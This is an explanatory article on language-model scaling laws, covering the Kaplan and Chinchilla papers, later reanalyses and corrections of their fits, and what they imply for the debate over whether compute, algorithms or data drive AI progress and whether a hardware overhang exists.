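# Scaling laws as evidence on whether compute or algorithms drive AI progress

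## What did the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers measure?

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. The two best known come from papers by researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022. Both sides cite these papers in a dispute over whether computing power or ideas do more to limit AI progress. The answer bears on how suddenly AI could advance. New computing power takes chips, electricity and money and arrives over years, while a developer can apply a better method at once on machines it already owns. If ideas are the scarcer ingredient, there may be a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computing power that better methods could suddenly put to much greater use.

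### Terms

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. Loss measures how badly it does this on unseen text, so lower is better. Loss is calculated as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

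Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a common approximation is C = 6ND. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six in all. With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as much text. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, points out that the approximation leaves out computation that grows with the length of the input, so it may not hold for models that process very long documents.

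A power law has the form y = a/x^k. Multiplying x by ten lowers y by the same percentage whatever the starting value of x, and the exponent k determines that percentage.

### Kaplan et al. (2020)

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how loss changes with parameters, training tokens and training compute in Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper fitted a separate power law for each input, which applies when the other inputs are not limiting performance. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in tokens and 0.050 in compute, where the compute figure assumes a model of the best size for that compute.

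These exponents are small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11% (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a Transformer hardly affected its loss once the number of parameters was fixed. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect, and a model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running memory from token to token, made a clear difference. The LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

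Kaplan and his coauthors found that the best model size grew as about C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves only C^0.27 for data. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text, stopping well before the loss levels off. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers then built much larger models but trained them on much the same amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

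Kaplan and colleagues warned that their laws could not all hold at large scale. If developers follow their advice, training text grows only as about C^0.26. The data law then sets a minimum loss that falls as about C^−0.03, more slowly than the C^−0.050 of the compute law. The two curves must cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossing near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. They described the point as many orders of magnitude away. It corresponds to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, and within about two years DeepMind was training models with about two thirds of that.

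### Hoffmann et al. (2022)

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) again studied how to divide compute between model size and training data, this time with larger models. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size four times, with runs of different planned lengths. For 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had reached the lowest loss at that point. The best size grew as C^0.50, and so did the best amount of data.
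- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets and spent each on models of many sizes. Plotted against size, the final loss forms a valley, because a small model lacks capacity and a large one sees too little text. A parabola through the points locates the bottom. The exponents were 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data.
- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs. It gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data.

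The equation is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. With compute fixed, the best split is the point where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. There, a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data.

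All three estimates imply that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates. The two that do not rely on the formula give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at any compute budget. By that standard, Gopher, at roughly one token per parameter, was far too large for its training text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text.

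| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, and its additional training data lowers it by about 0.09. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's score, reported in 2022, was above what forecasters had expected for mid-2023. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split between size and data, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the numerical precision, the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a trial on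 a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and precision alone gave a clearly lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues stated other limits. They had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. At high compute budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts, so even their rule might favour models that are too big. Every run in the analysis used less than one pass through the data, so the fit does not cover training on repeated text.

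### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the gap between the two papers' results, but later researchers traced most of it to other causes. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The OpenAI team had used one long schedule for every model, which worsens the results of short runs.

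*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines how each team counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the trends looked cleaner without them, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embeddings from the count and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent for the best model size was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with a corrected set, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

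In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the OpenAI set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two datasets, then changed it one step at a time. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which the OpenAI team had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for an inefficient batch size (the amount of text processed between updates).

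| Set-up in Porian and colleagues | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. In the Kaplan paper, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was as long as the whole run should have been for the smallest models, so they needed extra text just to finish warmup. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly. The decay schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed changed the exponent for model size by only about 0.03, and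 the setup that matched their result used no decay.

In Pearce and Song's simulation, the counting of parameters at small scale accounts for nearly the whole gap, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments a related counting error accounts for less than half. The two groups started from different versions of Kaplan's exponent, which probably explains some of the difference. In both explanations, Kaplan's advice to favour size came from how the team counted parameters in small models and trained them. Porian and colleagues also found that better warmup and tuning lowered the loss a good deal for small models and very little for large ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore make scaling look more effective than it is, which is a risk for any law that researchers fit at small scale and extend to larger models.

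### How the Chinchilla fit has held up

The published formula was also flawed. It implies that a model at Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had settled on 20. At the best split between model size and data, the same small percentage increase in either should lower the predicted loss equally. For Chinchilla, the predicted loss instead falls at a rate of 0.028 for proportional increases in size and 0.046 for data, as if the model still needed much more text.

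Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason. They recovered the data for about 240 runs from the coordinates and colours of the points in one of the paper's figures and fitted the equation again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them; one of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error. The corrected formula is

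L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it brings the best ratio back to about 20. For Chinchilla the two sides now both come to about 0.028. The predicted losses become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the predicted gain is only about half of what the published constants gave.

The correction also changes the predicted effect of extra compute. In Kaplan's law, the loss can fall toward zero, and every tenfold increase in compute reduces it by 11%. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, only the part of the loss above E can fall. It does so with an exponent of about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that part. At Chinchilla's scale, this part is only 0.16 out of 1.97, so the total loss would drop by about 3%. Neither the 11% nor the 3% measures how much more capable the model becomes.

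Besiroglu and colleagues also objected to the stated precision. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a size exponent between 0.454 and 0.455 from this method, and an interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted the same data and found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the original.

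The 20-to-1 ratio has held up under reanalysis. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differed from those implied by the listed model dimensions by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under three interpretations of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time. They also distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but kept it the same at every compute budget, while adding a constant to every count made the best ratio change as compute grew. Leaving out embeddings introduces roughly the second kind of error, so the result fits Pearce and Song's account.

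Predictions far beyond the data are much less secure. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. At that scale, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Imperfect fitting explains part of that spread, but on synthetic data, two fits with errors within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. A scaling law can therefore describe the runs behind it very well and still leave the compute needed for a much better model uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Published laws are also hard to check, because only 19 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed came with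 analysis code.

### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute used to run the model after training, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of use. Sardana and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this compute to the calculation and found that a developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model on more text.

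The corrected formula suggests that training a smaller model on more tokens with the same compute would raise the loss only modestly. If DeepMind had trained at 200 tokens per parameter with Chinchilla's compute, the model would have had about 22 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion training tokens, and its predicted loss would have been 1.99 instead of 1.97. Matching Chinchilla's predicted loss at that ratio would take roughly 60% more training compute. The resulting model would have about 28 billion parameters, and running it would take about 40% as much compute as running Chinchilla.

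Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists Meta's Llama 3-70B at 214 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B at 554. DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, has 400 per parameter in use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio has grown about 3.1 times a year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights. The biggest models have stayed closer to the rule. Llama 3.1-405B has about 39 tokens per parameter, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers still often train the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal point. Misjudging that point wastes fairly little compute. Czech and colleagues calculated that the fixed-budget method, which Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, overstated the best amount of text by about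 60%, and that following it would waste only 6.5% of the training compute.

The Chinchilla formula is also least accurate at lopsided ratios. It adds the penalties for size and data as if they were independent, whereas Kaplan's formula let them interact. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss across two large grids of runs and found that increasing size and data together helps more than the separate terms imply. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which restores the interaction with one extra constant. For the largest held-out runs, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. For comparison, the corrected formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by less than 5%.

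## How does each side read the scaling laws?

Both sides accept that loss falls predictably as training compute grows. Those who think compute drives progress emphasise how far the trend extends and how little the details of the network seem to affect it. Those who think algorithms drive progress emphasise how much compute each gain requires, and how much DeepMind gained with Chinchilla by using a similar amount of compute differently.

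### The compute reading

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the argument for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), ten months before the Kaplan paper. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and Sutton found similar patterns in speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't.

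"The Bitter Lesson" is partly an argument about algorithms, because search and learning, the two methods Sutton expected to keep improving with compute, are ideas that people had to come up with. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton declined to treat language models as a clear case of the lesson, noting that they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from their training text.

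In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) applied the argument to language models. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but at 175 billion GPT-3 was still on the predicted curve. Gwern, who had doubted such claims in the 2000s, wrote that their advocates had been right. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge.

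The argument has four steps:

1. Loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute.
2. The details of the architecture make little difference.
3. Lower loss brings greater ability.
4. Developers can therefore buy progress with compute, without new ideas.

The Kaplan paper bears on the first two steps. For the third, Gwern argued that a model first lowers its loss by learning letter frequencies and spelling, and that the remaining errors involve harder things, such as whether a character in a story is still alive. Choosing the right pronoun every time instead of guessing would lower the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, so a small fall in loss could reflect a large gain in understanding. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) consider the claim that error falls as a power law testable. They consider the claim that new abilities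 emerge as error falls untestable, because it leaves open which abilities will emerge and when.

Gwern also calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural ones. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. This is closer to the 19% that Kaplan's law predicts for the roughly 70-fold increase in compute between the two models. The correction doesn't weaken Gwern's case, since it means that GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than Gwern assumed.

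Other researchers reached similar views from experience. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, because the field lacked ideas. He wrote that after GPT-3, better algorithms were helpful but no longer necessary, though he thought this might change. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie describes spending months on specialised designs for computer vision. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat them. Albanie now calls his position the "Compute Theory of Everything".

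### Forecasts based on compute

If compute drives progress, forecasters can estimate when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when developers can afford enough compute. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) does this for transformative AI, defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the training compute required using several biological comparisons, including the computation done by a human brain and by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected how quickly spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. Epoch AI describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. Cotra modeled better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute required.

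Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The review instead uses Epoch AI's estimate that they improved threefold each year. Putting Epoch AI's figures for compute and algorithms into a later version of the model moves its date from 2043 to 2030. The threefold figure is disputed, but if it is even roughly right, the best-known forecast based on compute was wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress.

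### The algorithms reading

Critics of the compute reading often start from the small exponents. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so by Kaplan's law the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Ord calls this scaling poor but predictable. He suggests the laws impressed people at OpenAI because companies could still afford to spend thousands of times more, and the potential rewards were large enough to justify it.

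Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues more broadly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that architecture and training techniques determine how much performance a unit of compute yields. As evidence, she points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data, along with techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, letting it use tools or training it on the outputs of a stronger model.

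These comparisons overstate the savings, because a model with few parameters may still have used a lot of training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla used. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It is 22 times as large as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much compute. Llama-3 8B still did better with less compute, so data and methods must have made a real difference, but a smaller one than the parameter counts suggest.

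Hooker has since developed the argument further in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, and co-founded a company, Adaption Labs, to build models that adapt to new tasks without expensive retraining. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that she expects most labs to stop quadrupling the size of their models each year because of "saturation in the architecture". Her alternative still needs compute, but she wants to use more of it when the model answers a question and less in pretraining.

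Chinchilla is the algorithms side's clearest example from the scaling papers. It beat a model four times its size at similar training compute, mainly because DeepMind used a better rule for dividing that compute between parameters and text.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does not fit clearly on either side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He first estimated three- to fivefold and raised the figure after readers commented. Byrnes counts better data separately and considers it important. He thinks people exaggerate the progress in learning algorithms for language models. But he expects a different kind of AI that would need very little compute to replace these models,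 so he puts more weight on ideas in the long run than Hooker does.

### What the laws can and cannot show

To fit a scaling law, researchers keep the method fixed and vary the compute. A developer can use the result to predict what would happen if they used the same method with more compute. Kaplan's curves show that, within the range tested, more compute lowered the loss without any new idea.

Scaling laws do not show how much of the historical progress came from compute, because compute and methods improved at the same time. In Kaplan's law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. A new method that makes each operation ten times as productive has the same effect, so someone who knows only that the loss fell by 11% over several years cannot tell which happened. They would also need to know how much compute developers used and how their methods changed, and a law fitted to one method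 does not include that information.

Neil Thompson, who studies computing power and innovation at MIT, says in MIT's *Q&A* that it is hard to separate causation from correlation when performance and computing power both rise over time. For this reason, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, divided the credit between compute and algorithms using "augmented" scaling laws, which, unlike ordinary ones, also allow for progress in methods. They fitted these laws to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023.

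The step about architecture is also weaker than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues found that width and depth hardly mattered within the Transformer family, but they also found a clear difference between Transformers and LSTMs. They did not compare different sources of training text or the later stages of training, where many of Hooker's examples lie. Gwern suggested that older networks would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. But this debate is about efficiency, since a more efficient method can substitute for additional compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes scaling laws as a way of quantifying Sutton's lesson, and says they also show the importance of better architectures and training algorithms, which have steeper scaling laws.

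The small exponents favour algorithms less clearly than critics suggest. If a tenfold increase in compute improves performance only slightly, so does a method that is merely ten times as efficient. Ord similarly argues that ordinary algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result without changing how steeply that requirement rises. Only a method with a larger exponent would change that. For all other methods, the comparison depends on whether the next tenfold gain is easier to get from chips or from research, which the exponent does not measure.

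Chinchilla shows that one idea can replace a good deal of compute, but DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find it. Byrnes thinks the correction came late because it mattered little until training runs were very large, and because the experiments were expensive. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) also reports that the largest advances, above all the Transformer, needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That conclusion rests mostly on a literature review, since the accompanying experiments used a model of only 165 million parameters.

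DeepMind may have used more compute than it needed to find Chinchilla's rule. The largest budget in its fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.5% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Pearce and Song later recovered almost the same exponent with models of at most 4.6 million parameters. They already knew the answer, though, and results at that scale alone might not have persuaded anyone to redesign a model with tens of billions of parameters. Still, much of what was missing in 2020 seems to have been more careful analysis.

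### What each reading implies for a hardware overhang

On the compute reading, an overhang can build up when organisations have powerful hardware but don't use it for AI. Gwern thought this was happening in 2020. Google and DeepMind had the machines and money to match GPT-3, but in Gwern's view they lacked the conviction that scaling would work. OpenAI was able to build GPT-3 because it was willing to spend far more on one model than others had. This kind of overhang shrinks as companies spend more. Once they are using most of the available hardware, they have to wait for new chips and data centres, and progress should be more gradual.

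On the algorithms reading, spending on hardware can make the overhang larger, because every new data centre adds to the compute a better method could use. Ord describes a scenario in which someone discovers a learning architecture with much stronger returns to scale and the industry turns its data centres over to it, producing a sudden jump in capabilities. Byrnes also expects a sudden advance, because a type of AI that needs little compute could improve through many quick experiments.

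Chinchilla can be taken as a small overhang of this kind. DeepMind needed no new chips to benefit from the rule, so the hardware that trained Gopher had been underused. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a model with the best split between size and data could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's training compute. (The constants that DeepMind published imply about a quarter.) At the rate that Ord cites, with training compute quadrupling each year, developers would have gained as much as this halving from about six months of growth in compute. It was also a one-time gain, since a developer who has found the best split cannot improve on it.

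The gain also didn't arrive at once, because developers had to train new models to get it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern described the largest existing models as undertrained and predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for models that use all their parameters on every token. Gwern still believed in scaling, but now expected developers to put more of their additional compute into training data.

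Whether a much larger overhang exists depends partly on how much compute researchers need to find better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, a slowdown in compute therefore also slows the discovery of better methods, and runaway software improvement on a fixed stock of hardware is impossible. Byrnes expects the opposite for the kind of AI he has in mind.

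## How much of the progress came from compute, algorithms and data?

Researchers can use a scaling law to measure how much compute a new method saves. They take the loss the new method reaches and use the old method's scaling curve to estimate how much training compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. The ratio of that amount to the compute the new method used is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10^21 FLOP to match what the new one does with 10^20, the gain is tenfold.

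Gains from compute, algorithms and data multiply together, so researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain. For example, two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each gets half the credit.

### Estimates from historical models

The best-known estimate comes from the augmented scaling laws of Ho and colleagues. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarise the result as a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little over 60% of the combined gain and better methods account for the rest.

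In a fit like this, any progress that compute does not explain counts as progress in methods, including gains from better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise counts algorithms and data together, as "software progress". The 22,000-fold figure may also be too high. Models with more compute also tend to look more efficient, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

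### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, removing one component of a modern model at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), learning-rate schedules and optimizers.

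Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped, so a modern Transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. Even after adding generous estimates from the literature for inventions they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

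Researchers found most of the progress by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, subtracted 1.9 from each loss to allow for the unpredictability of text, and fitted a power law relating the remaining loss to compute for each architecture. The Transformers' loss fell with a larger exponent, so their advantage over LSTMs grew with scale.

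| Where Gundlach and colleagues compared the two | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Adjusted loss of 3.4 | 7.9-fold |
| Adjusted loss of 2.5 | 29-fold |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77-fold |
| Compute typical of 2023, by extrapolation | 352-fold |

The last row assumes an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's advice on model size, so it leaves out later refinements that the other rows include. Other estimates for the earlier period are similar. Ho and colleagues estimated a 60-fold gain from the switch, and in 2025 Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. They also found only about a 1.7-fold gain from components such as normalization and a newer encoding of word order.

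Gundlach and colleagues call the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. They also put Chinchilla's rule in this category. It doesn't change the scaling exponent, but its gain grows because Kaplan's advice, which nearly agrees with Chinchilla's at the scales Kaplan tested, diverges from it at larger ones. By 2023, following Chinchilla's rule instead of Kaplan's gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.7-fold. By contrast, the main refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

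The full reconstruction gives a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute. On a log scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule account for 88% of that gain, and the full reconstruction accounts for about four fifths of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOP, and Chinchilla used several million times as much. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that fits that matched the data equally well disagreed widely when extrapolated to only 300 times the measured compute. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before Chinchilla, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

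Another objection, made in the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, is that the ablations cover six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. The comment cites the mixture-of-experts designs in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues included a twofold gain for such designs, taken from the literature, but left out tokenizers and data because the estimates were too uncertain.

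### Why the shares depend on the order of counting

When a new method changes the exponent of a scaling law, the compute it saves depends on scale, which makes it difficult to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute. Suppose a new method raises the exponent in Kaplan's law from 0.050 to 0.055, and that both methods reach the same loss with one unit of compute. With x units, the new method reaches a loss proportional to x^−0.055. To match it, the old method needs x^(0.055/0.050) = x^1.1 units, or x^0.1 times as much compute. This ratio grows about 1.26-fold with each tenfold rise in compute, and is about five after a ten-million-fold rise.

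The new method's share of the credit now depends on which change we count first, and either order describes the events correctly. Switching methods at one unit of compute achieved nothing, so if we count the switch first, all of the later progress is credited to compute. If we count the growth in compute first, the switch is credited with a fivefold gain.

The Transformer is a larger example of this problem. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, its advantage over the LSTM grew more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023 because developers were using more compute. A year-by-year measure of efficiency would count that growth as steady algorithmic progress, even though the Transformer was invented in 2017. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. If every new model is the same Transformer with more compute, efficiency rises steadily relative to an LSTM but not relative to the first Transformer.

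This weakens both readings of the scaling laws, because the Transformer and the growth in compute would each have produced far less progress without the other. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. In a hardware overhang, a scale-dependent improvement would most benefit whoever already had the largest stock of chips, and small experiments would underestimate the benefit.

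Estimates of algorithmic progress leave out some ideas. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes the work needed to keep chips busy as they get faster and developers link more of them together. If a company uses the same percentage of its chips' peak speed as last year but trains larger models, an outside observer will record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress. Yet the company may have needed a lot of new engineering to keep that percentage from falling.

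### Separating data from models

Most estimates combine the effects of algorithms and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate them. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models using combinations of the recipes and texts, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The texts range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection built using a classifier trained to select useful text.

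They could not fairly compare losses, because models trained on different texts have an advantage on different test sets. They used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on a log scale. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores. (This figure is unrelated to the 88% in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.) If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

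These results are consistent with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues give to the Transformer, because Patel and Han start in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their total. Together, the two studies suggest that one very large change in architecture came first, and that much of the later efficiency gain came from better text.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio would hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen training text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times. Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much compute as the largest models in this experiment.

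They also think compute-equivalent gain understates the value of research on models, which in their view mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research on architecture has gone into preventing these problems. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP shows almost none of this benefit, because small models rarely have these problems. Byrnes makes much the same point about keeping chips in use.

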